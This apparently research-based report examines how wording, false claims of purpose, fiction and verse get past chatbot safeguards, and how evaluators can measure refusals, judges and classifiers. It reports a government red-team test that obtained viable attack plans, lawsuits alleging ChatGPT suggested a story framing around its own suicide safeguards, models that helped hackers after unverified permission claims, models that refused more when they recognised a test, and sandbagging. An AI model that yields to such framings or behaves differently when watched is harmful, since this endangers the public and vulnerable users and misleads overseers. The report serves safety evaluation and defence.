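In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once. It labels the platforms A, B, C and D and does not reveal which is which.

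*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes investigators who posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with ready-made prompts from academic studies and two research organisations, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each message on the previous answer. They planned to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours, and every platform produced such information in under 12.

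All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO says that its investigators overcame this with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", but it has not published the prompts. In a reply quoted in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), Anthropic concedes that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. So a false context probably helped change the outcome. That would fit Franco's results, in which a plausible purpose worked better than a fixed disguise.

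The office judged the information from all four platforms viable, by which it meant that someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. Its investigators consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested locations. They did not build anything, and they left some steps unchecked because of safety and time constraints. They also found a few geographical mistakes in the plans.

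GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. If the time saving is real, it matters more than the refusals. To measure it, GAO would have needed a second team doing the same task with only a search engine.

Four successes in four tests show that such failures were possible on every platform, but not how common they were. They also can't be used to rank the companies, because no platform faced both scenarios. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The tests don't measure the effect of register either, and the office does not say whether any of its techniques involved fiction or another literary form.

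### Three replies out of 325

Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and counted three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policy. An attack success rate that low would be an excellent result for a chatbot in most of the studies described so far, but the investigators' office still obtained a viable plan.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each reply has a probability *p* of being unsafe, and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in *n* attempts is

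$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.9% and replies are independent, a user who sends 100 messages has about a 60% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, and a user who sends 325 has about a 95% chance. Real replies are not independent. The investigators adapted to each refusal, which should have raised their chances of getting an unsafe reply, while a suspended account would have ended their attempts.

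A user can also assemble a plan from answers that are each acceptable on their own. A judge model that evaluates replies one at a time would miss this, however accurate it is. And OpenAI was evaluating its own product, so an outside judge might have counted more than three.

Kevin Walsh of the accountability office described a similar tally to explain the companies' view. One company, which he did not name but which was probably OpenAI, had looked at more than 300 prompts and found that about a third drew harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. FedScoop quotes Walsh as saying, "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" He added that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

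Some of the safeguards acted too late. One company suspended the covert account after testing finished, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. The office could not tell whether those deletions were deliberate. Anthropic told the office that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. That is sensible, but a layer that acts the next day can only limit further use.

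All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that the office had used earlier models, and Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. The companies' claims are plausible because models change quickly, but only repeating the tests would show whether they are true. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans early hearings on AI risks.

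### Fiction and verse in the self-harm lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from one of the organisations representing the family, says that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and helped with Adam's plans.

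The family alleges that ChatGPT told Adam it could discuss the subject if he was asking for a story, and that he later gave that explanation. If this is right, ChatGPT itself suggested the change of context that weakened its safeguards.

In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting round ChatGPT's protections. Both sides therefore seem to accept that safeguards were triggered and then failed, but they disagree about why and about who is responsible.

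On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called "Helping people when they need it most" that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI was describing the product in general, not Adam's conversations in particular. The problem it described is also broader than the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, because it includes safeguards failing as well as a change of character.

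OpenAI promised changes in the post, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) mentions two of them: refining how ChatGPT blocks content and making emergency services easier to reach. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. In October, it reported that an updated GPT-5 had stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, a test that OpenAI wrote and graded itself. Even if the figure is accurate, a failure rate of a few per cent matters when so many people have these conversations. In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

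The family also argues that OpenAI had a way to stop such conversations and chose not to use it. According to Bloomberg Government, the complaint compares this with the technology the company uses to block requests for copyrighted material. Such a hard stop would depend less on the model's judgement of a story or a poem. But it would also cut off people in distress mid-conversation, which could harm them too.

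In a second case, *Gray v. OpenAI*, filed in Los Angeles in January 2026, a mother alleges that ChatGPT turned her adult son's favourite children's book into a lullaby about his death, and that he later died by suicide. If the allegation is accurate, the lullaby was dangerous because of what it encouraged, not because it contained forbidden information, so an attack success rate might not have counted it.

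These are still allegations. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, or whether fiction or verse made a difference. The proceedings are moving slowly:

- After a hearing on 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the California cases, including *Raine* and *Gray*. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The judge paused them until a trial judge could take over.
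- By July there were about two dozen. Lawyers for the families expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, and the litigation could last for years.
- In October, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare with earlier claims against Meta. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

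A court could eventually order the release of full conversations, which would be better evidence than the excerpts each side has chosen. Even then, a single conversation cannot show what ChatGPT would have said to the same person if the word "story" had never come up.

### What attackers typed

People who misuse AI for crime have less reason to word their requests in a literary style than one might expect. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files that hackers had left behind while using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed the files online by accident.

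Cisco Talos found that users usually claimed to have permission, for instance by saying they owned the target system, and the model complied without requiring proof. It found no encoded text or other elaborate disguise.

One man was sending bulk email to millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up and called the messages close to phishing. When he replied that they were former members of his own website, the model dropped its objection and even offered an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted him. It failed because it accepted a false statement of fact, not because it misunderstood an unfamiliar register, since its first reply had described the problem accurately.

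The closest thing to a change of register in the logs was one group's use of neutral words instead of openly hostile ones in its instructions. This recalls the finding that explicit vocabulary mattered more than rhyme or metre in Qwen3-14B. The group also split the work so that no single request revealed its purpose, so it is impossible to tell how much the wording contributed.

Cisco Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection, but its cases are more mixed. In several of them, models repeatedly required proof of authorisation or refused outright. One model refused to run an attack on a live website without written permission, although in other conversations with the same user a short claim of ownership was enough. Another strongly objected to helping someone build a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, but only after supplying a working version. A third user met so much resistance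 that he switched to a model without safeguards, so better handling of verse by commercial assistants would not have stopped him.

The logs are not a representative sample. They come from people careless enough to expose them, who may also be less likely to use elaborate disguises. A project that a model refused at the first message would leave little record, so successful misuse is probably over-represented. Some of the users seem to have been legitimate security researchers. The analysis gives no total number of conversations, so readers cannot estimate how often a claim of permission works.

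Computer security is also an unusual subject, because the same action can be a crime or a paid job depending on who has agreed to it. A claim of permission is therefore relevant, and honest users often make one, but it is weak evidence of innocence because, like a fearful tone, it is easy to fake.

### How much the literary results matter in practice

If plain false claims about the user's purpose often work, the practical danger of verse is smaller than its attack success rate suggests. Suppose such a claim gets an attacker answers to 60 out of 100 requests and a poem gets answers to 40. If the claim would also have worked on 35 of those 40, the poem adds only five. Bisconti and colleagues measured the total success rate of poems, which corresponds to the 40. Nobody has measured how many requests succeed only with a poem, because the verse studies did not compare poems with simple lies about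 the user's purpose.

The five could still be important. A claim of permission is plausible for testing a website but not for building a weapon, so a disguise may be more useful where the potential harm is greatest. The government test is only partial reassurance, since the investigators succeeded with common techniques but did not say which ones. Criminals may also turn to less obvious approaches if companies start to demand proof of permission.

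For people in distress, the comparison with a plain lie is beside the point. Someone may write a poem about wanting to die because that is how they deal with their feelings, or start a story whose main character resembles them. They have changed register without choosing to avoid a safeguard, and may not know that one exists. Such innocent changes call for different measurements from deliberate ones:

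| | Deliberate change | Innocent change |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for it | To get an answer that the assistant would withhold | Habit, expression, or a suggestion from the assistant |
| Likely response to a refusal | Try another wording | Give up, feel rejected, or carry on |
| Most relevant rate | Success in any of many attempts | Failure in a typical conversation |
| Worst reply | Usable help with harming others | Encouragement, or a failure to notice the danger |

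Most of the studies that worded requests as poems or stories fit the middle column. Those texts are weak evidence of what a frightened teenager would write, and the studies' judges did not check whether the assistant missed signs of distress. The simulated therapy-like conversations are closer to real use, but other models wrote the users' messages.

The *Raine* case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a user set out to evade a chatbot's protections. OpenAI says the user evaded them, while his family says he took up the chatbot's own suggestion. The distinction matters less for the user's safety than it does with a hacker, because someone who invents a story to get information about suicide is still in danger, perhaps more so than someone who asks openly.

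An assistant can't treat every sad poem as an emergency, because novelists, songwriters and people who have lost someone have good reasons to write about suicide. The best evidence of risk is often in what the user said before the request. A request for a scene about a character's death is more worrying from a user who has described wanting to die for weeks than from a novelist starting a new chat.

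## How to test where a constraint sits

When an assistant refuses a request written in plain prose but answers it when it is rewritten as a poem, the cause could be its safety training, a filter, the system prompt or a change in what the poem asks for. An evaluator can separate these explanations by varying one thing at a time and sending harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Content, register and access point

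The test includes every combination of three factors. The first is content. Each harmful request has a harmless twin on the same topic, with words that sound about as alarming. For a request about poisoning someone with cleaning products, the twin might ask which products a household should store apart. The second is register, so both twins appear in plain prose, in verse and in any other register of interest.

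The third factor is the access point, and there are up to four:

- the model's weights, run privately
- the company's programming interface, without a system prompt
- the same interface, with a realistic system prompt
- the public app or website

Testing 200 pairs of twins in three registers at four access points gives 4,800 combinations, or 24,000 replies if the evaluator collects five per combination. For a closed model, outsiders can use only the last three access points.

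Suppose a model run privately withholds help from 80% of harmful requests in prose and 50% in verse, and the public app withholds it from 96% and 90%. The app's filters may work equally well on prose and verse, even though the gap between them has shrunk from 30 points to 6. If the model itself behaves the same way in the app, then for every 100 requests of each kind, the filters stopped 16 of the 20 it would have helped with in prose and 40 of the 50 in verse, which is four-fifths in both cases.

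The evaluator should send each version of the request in a new conversation. They should send the versions in random order over a short period, because companies change models and filters without notice. In the app, accounts should have the same age settings and no stored memory.

### Making the versions comparable

A poem can differ from its prose version in several ways besides register, and each needs its own control:

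| Possible difference | Control |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Readers who have not seen the prose write down what the poem asks for. The evaluator drops the pair if they describe a different request. |
| Explicitness | An extra prose version uses words as indirect as the poem's. |
| Length | An extra prose version is as long as the poem. |
| Task | Every version asks for the same kind of answer, in the same form. |

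Each harmless poem should be as long and obscure as its harmful counterpart. Otherwise, the refusal rates on the two sets can't be compared fairly.

It also helps to use more than one wording in each register, because an ordinary paraphrase can change a model's response. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used 300 requests at five levels of harm, each with two paraphrases. Testing several levels of harm is useful here too. A model may refuse the worst requests and answer the mildest ones whatever the register, so register is most likely to affect the requests in between.

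### How many replies to collect

A language model's word choices are usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. If a model answers a borderline request half the time in both prose and verse, a single test of each version will give different results half the time, and the evaluator could mistake this for an effect of verse.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation in four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the replies did not all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or full answer). With Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall result 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one reply per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and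 ten if the test mixes temperatures. Some of the variation came from the judge, not the model. Of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5's label changed at temperature zero, at least nine changed only because of judge error.

Extra replies cannot replace extra requests, though, because replies to the same request resemble each other. For *n* requests with *m* replies each, the number of independent replies that would give as much information is roughly

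$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same request. If ρ is 0.8, 200 requests with ten replies each are worth about 244 independent replies, so 1,800 of the 2,000 replies have added very little. Once the evaluator has enough replies to label each request reliably, writing more requests is a better use of time.

### Coding the replies

A fall in refusals from 90% to 60% could mean that the model now answers another 30% of the harmful requests. It could also mean that the model asks what the user meant, or comments on a request written as a poem without answering it. The evaluator therefore needs separate codes for a full answer, a partial answer, a clarifying question, a deflection, a refusal and a blocked reply. The evaluator should also record whether the reply shows that the model understood the request.

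Li and colleagues' scheme is a good starting point because it separates how much a reply helps from the reason the model gives for withholding help. Two human coders labelled 100 test replies as full, partial or no compliance, and they agreed on every one. A judge model matched their labels on 95. In the main study, the judge refused to classify 0.5% of the replies. People should read any replies the judge refuses to classify, since it is more likely to refuse when the content is seriously harmful.

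In about 1% of the refusals, the model claimed to be unable to help. The evaluator should record such a claim as a stated reason, not as evidence of inability, because a model can answer "I can't" and then do the same thing in the next conversation.

The evaluator should give blocked replies a separate label, because dropping them would cause the same problems as the missing replies in Franco's study. If the interface identifies which classifier blocked a reply, the evaluator should record that too.

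### Checking the judges in each register

A judge model that is accurate on prose may be much less accurate on verse. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety judges, all seven judges missed more unsafe replies when the text was an acrostic, which hides a message in the initial letters. When the task was to join pieces of text, the typical judge wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe replies. Some judges apparently responded to the format of the task rather than the content of the reply.

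Judges can also react to the style of a reply. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) took 300 replies giving advice in fields such as finance and had a model reword each in ten ways, for example more formally, less explicitly or at greater length. Six judges usually kept the same verdict on whether a reply was safe after it was reworded. But most judges gave nearly every reply the same verdict, so their verdicts would often have matched by chance. Their consistency beyond chance was much lower. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the original replies unsafe.

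Clearer instructions may not solve this. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges rarely changed their evaluations when the instructions defined safety differently from their own prior view. An evaluator who wants partial answers to count as unsafe should therefore check that the judge applies that rule.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with several thousand human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result reflects accuracy on difficult cases, not accuracy in general. The finding still matters here because difficult cases are probably more common in verse.

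To see how judge error could create an effect of register, suppose 10% of replies are truly unsafe in both prose and verse. The judge catches 95% of these in both registers, but wrongly flags 2% of the safe replies to prose and 20% of the safe replies to verse. It will report a rate of 11.3% for prose and 27.5% for verse, a difference of 16 points that does not exist. If people have measured the judge's errors in each register, the evaluator can correct the rate:

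$$u = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Here *q* is the share of replies the judge labels unsafe, *s* the share of truly unsafe replies it catches, *f* the share of safe replies it wrongly flags, and *u* the corrected rate. For verse, (0.275 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) gives the true 10%.

Estimating *s* and *f* requires human labels on a random sample from each register, including replies the judge called safe. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports the two kinds of error separately for different styles of text. An evaluator needs the same breakdown here, because a single figure for agreement with people would hide differences between styles. The evaluator should also choose the main judge and the main comparison before seeing any results, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) did with its judge.

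### Why an answer tells more than a refusal

If a model answers a request competently in one register, it has the ability to answer, so its refusal of the same request in another register must come from the policy layer. One good answer in verse is enough to show this, even if the model refused the other 99 poems.

The answer has to be competent, and a judge's "unsafe" label does not guarantee that. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled a reply harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check the answer. The evaluator should also check that the request did not supply the information, that the system did not look it up with a search tool in one register but not the other, and that the same model wrote both replies.

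If the system gives no competent answer in any register tested, there are at least two possible explanations: it may lack the ability, or its policy may hold in all of those registers. More attempts will not distinguish them. Even if 300 independent attempts produced no competent answers, the true rate of such answers could still be as high as about 1%, and that limit applies only to wordings like those tested.

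The difference between refusing and not knowing matters for a model that people can download. They can train it to stop refusing, but they would have to teach it anything it doesn't know.

A separate ability test can distinguish between the explanations by showing what a model can do when nothing holds it back. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes two ways to argue that a model is unable to do something dangerous. The direct way is to give the model the task under realistic conditions, with proper incentives, and show that it fails. The indirect way is to show that it lacks a skill the task requires. For a chemical question, that might mean testing the model on harmless chemistry of the same difficulty.

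Both methods assume that the model is trying its best. If it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*, it will look less able than it is. Question format can also mislead. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that measured safety differs between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so an evaluator who tests ability with one and refusal with the other may mistake an effect of format for a difference between ability and refusal.

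An official test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows the value of reporting ability and policy separately. British and American government evaluators asked it to attack a simulated company network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such operations, so it fell short because it lacked the skill. If the evaluators had reported only whether it completed the attack, readers might have credited its safeguards.

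### Removing an ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company can try to turn a policy into an architectural limit by removing the relevant knowledge from the model. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and filters on its own service would not apply to people who ran the model themselves.

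According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

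Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

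The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. This is unsurprising because exploiting a program depends largely on understanding code, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. Allowing three attempts may also understate the effect. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, a drop of about 12 points instead of 9.5.

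Although Moonshot removed cyberattack material, the 81% indicates that Kimi K3.1 Pro can usually still do such tasks, so a refusal is much more likely to come from its policy layer than from a lack of knowledge. The comparison with and without the material is a good model for other companies, because a change in the refusal rate would not have shown how much ability remained.

### Sensitivity and bias

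A lower refusal rate on harmful verse could have two causes. The model may be worse at telling harmful poems from harmless ones, or it may be less ready to refuse poems of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study memory and perception, separates the two. Let *H* be the refusal rate on harmful requests and *F* the refusal rate on harmless ones. *Sensitivity* is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

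and *response bias* is

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(95%) is 1.64 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. A higher *d′* means the model is better at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, and a *d′* of 0 means it refuses both equally often. *c* is negative if the model generally tends to refuse and positive if it tends to answer.

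Suppose a model gives these results, with two possible outcomes for verse:

| Register | *H* (%) | *F* (%) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 95 | 10 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Verse, first outcome | 60 | 5 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Verse, second outcome | 60 | 0.4 | 2.91 | 1.20 |

In both outcomes, the model refuses 60% of the harmful poems, so the attack success rate could be identical. In the first, the model has become both less sensitive and less ready to refuse. If only its bias had changed, it would have refused about 90% of the harmful poems at a false refusal rate of 5%. In the second, only its bias has changed. The model separates harmful verse from harmless verse almost as well as it does in prose, but it now answers most doubtful cases.

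The difference between these outcomes depends on whether *F* is 5% or 0.4%, so the evaluator needs many harmless poems. A rate of 0.4% is one refusal in 250, so a smaller sample may contain no refusals, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, but the resulting *d′* then depends on the sample size. If *H* is 60% and the model refuses none of the harmless poems, *d′* is about 2.83 with 100 harmless poems and 2.39 with 30. The evaluator should therefore use the same number of requests in every register.

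The method also assumes that a change affecting only bias leaves *d′* the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models' judgements and found that it held approximately. In the 14 comparisons where no result was too extreme to move, bias shifted reliably every time, while *d′* did so only three times. Across all 72 comparisons, *d′* changed by 0.14 on average. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between registers is therefore weak evidence that verse affects sensitivity, but the fall of about 1 in the first outcome would be hard to explain by a change in bias alone.

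A low *d′* does not show that the model failed to recognise the harm, because it describes only the model's refusals.

### What system prompts change

In November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth applied this analysis to 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. A third of the prompts were vague, a third explicit, and a third also told the model what to do when it was unsure. The users' requests stayed the same throughout. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under each prompt, and three leading closed models received 28 to 30 requests.

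System prompts mainly changed the models' bias. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusing (average *c* of 0.30) than under prompts that emphasised answering (0.55). For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and false refusals from 4.0% to 6.7%. The emphasis also affected sensitivity, but the effect was smaller and its direction varied between models.

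Clearer prompts had a similar effect:

| System prompt | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a rule for uncertain cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The differences in *c* were statistically significant, but those in *d′* were not. Sensitivity depended much more on the model, ranging from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the closed models is uncertain because they were tested on only eight to ten unsafe requests. The main result held when Gupta and Tanwisuth left those models out.

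The coding of the replies is the weakest part of the study. The judge, a small Llama model, was given only the reply and not the request. A person labelled 105 replies and agreed with the final automatic labels on 72. The person classed 27 replies as safe help, meaning a limited answer or a safer alternative, but the automatic labels matched on only five of them. Of the rest, 15 were labelled full compliance and six were labelled refusals. Those six matter most because *d′* and *c* are calculated only from which replies count as refusals. The person also made mistakes, which explain some of the disagreement.

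The calculation also treats a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. If the model responds to a harmful request by asking what the information is for, that counts the same as a full answer. This could partly explain why sensitivity was lower under prompts that encouraged clarification (2.28) than under those that encouraged answering (2.46).

Gupta and Tanwisuth did not vary the user's register, but an evaluator could adapt their prompts to test its effect. The evaluator would run the prose requests under several system prompts, from permissive to cautious, and plot *H* against *F* for each. The resulting curve would show how the model's two refusal rates move together when mainly its bias changes. If the results for verse fall on the same curve, verse has probably changed only the bias. If they fall below it, sensitivity has dropped as well. This comparison would rely less on the bell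 curves that *d′* assumes, because the evaluator would have measured the curve for prose directly.

### From results to layers

The table gives the most likely source of the constraint for some common patterns:

| Pattern | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The model run privately refuses in prose and answers in verse | Safety training that depends on wording |
| The model run privately answers, but the interface blocks the request before any reply | Input classifier |
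| The interface cuts off a reply partway through | Output classifier |
| The model answers without a system prompt and deflects with one | System prompt |
| The interface answers, but the app refuses or treats two accounts differently | Application rules, or the app's own system prompt |
| The model refuses harmful and harmless verse about equally often | General wariness of verse |
| No register draws a competent answer, and the model passes a separate ability test | Policy that holds across the registers tested |
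| No register draws a competent answer, and the model fails harmless tasks that need the same skill | Missing knowledge or skill |
| The system agrees to act in every register, but nothing happens | Missing tool or permission |

These are inferences from behaviour, and more than one layer can produce the same reply. If an assistant politely says it can discuss only cleaning products, that reply might come from the system prompt or from training on similar prompts. One layer can also hide another. If a filter blocks every harmful poem before the model can reply, testers can't see how the model would have responded.

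Comparing access points has its own weakness, because a company may run a different version of the model from the one it has released, as DeepSeek possibly does. The evaluator can check for this by asking harmless questions in plain prose at each access point. If the replies differ in quality or style, the difference on harmful requests may not come from a filter. Company staff can avoid most of these problems by switching layers off one at a time and reading the logs. An outside evaluator who cannot do this should report the likely layer and any others that would explain the results.

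### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Qwen3-32B responded to 55 harmful requests 500 times each, and a judge model read the reasoning Qwen wrote before each reply. Qwen refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it concluded that the user was testing its safety. These are correlations, and some requests may look both more harmful and more like tests. The researchers also chose these 55 requests because they drew the most remarks about testing, so such remarks are probably rarer with other requests.

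This could distort a comparison of registers. Many benchmark requests in prose have been public for years and are blunter than most real users' requests, so a newly written poem may look less like a test. Suppose a model identifies 40% of the prose requests and 10% of the poems as likely safety tests, and refuses 80% of those requests and 35% of the rest. It will refuse 53% of the prose requests and about 40% of the poems, even though register has no direct effect on refusals. The bias could also run the other way, because a dangerous request in verse is unusual and might itself look like a test.

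The evaluator cannot fix this by discarding replies in which the model mentions a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons linked to such remarks in the open-weight model QwQ-32B, and held those neurons at their usual level for text without such remarks. The remarks almost disappeared, and refusals fell too, even in replies that would not have mentioned a test. The remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals.

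The evaluator also cannot find out how the model behaves with real users just by suppressing those neurons. About half of the fall in refusals came from the neurons' own contribution to refusal, so suppressing them weakens the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

A better approach is to write new requests in every register, modelled on how people write to assistants, and have readers rate how much each one looks like a test. The evaluator can then add the familiar benchmark wording as another prose version. If the model refuses that version more often than new prose with the same meaning, it has probably recognised the benchmark or learned its phrasing in safety training. The new prose is then the fairer baseline for verse.

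## What this means for deploying assistants

Model developers can change a model's training and the classifiers around it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually controls only the system prompt and what the assistant is able to do. Regulators can ask both for evidence. All three can make safety depend less on wording, but most of the measures add false refusals or require more computing or engineering time.

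### Checking replies as well as requests

People can word a request for instructions in many more ways than an assistant can word a useful answer. Someone who asks in verse how to remove a wine stain still needs to know which product to use and how long to leave it on. If the assistant replies in plain prose, a classifier applied to the reply processes much the same text whatever the style of the request.

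This advantage shrinks if the reply is disguised too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that hired testers got some dangerous replies past a classifier because the replies used metaphors or riddles that made sense only alongside the request. But disguise makes a model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two kinds of disguise. An attacker might therefore get a wrong answer, though the gap between the two lower scores suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others.

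Anthropic has published results for two generations of classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first, which began with a list of permitted and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had Claude use the list to write sample requests and replies, then had these translated into other languages and rewritten in the styles of known attacks. It trained one classifier on requests and another on replies.

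This is the remedy that mismatched generalisation suggests, applied to the filter instead of the model. The filter cut the success rate of 10,000 attack prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals of real users' messages rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be chance.

Anthropic then invited the public to defeat the classifiers. In a week, 339 people got past them on at least the first of eight forbidden questions, and four did so on all eight. One of the four used what researchers call a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all eight questions. Some of the most successful participants used role-play or replaced alarming words with harmless ones.

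### The second generation

For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. This caught more disguised replies but took more computation. They then added a lighter check in front of it, so that the exchange classifier assessed only suspicious conversations. In the final system, that first check is a linear probe on Claude's internal states, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

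The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
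| Exchange classifier with a cheaper first check | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The clearest result is the lower cost, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports as about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because failures were rare. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust, the newest would still do this well by chance about one time in seven. The testers' questions and rewards also changed over the same period.

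The 0.05% refusal rate is low, at around 500 refusals per million requests. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.

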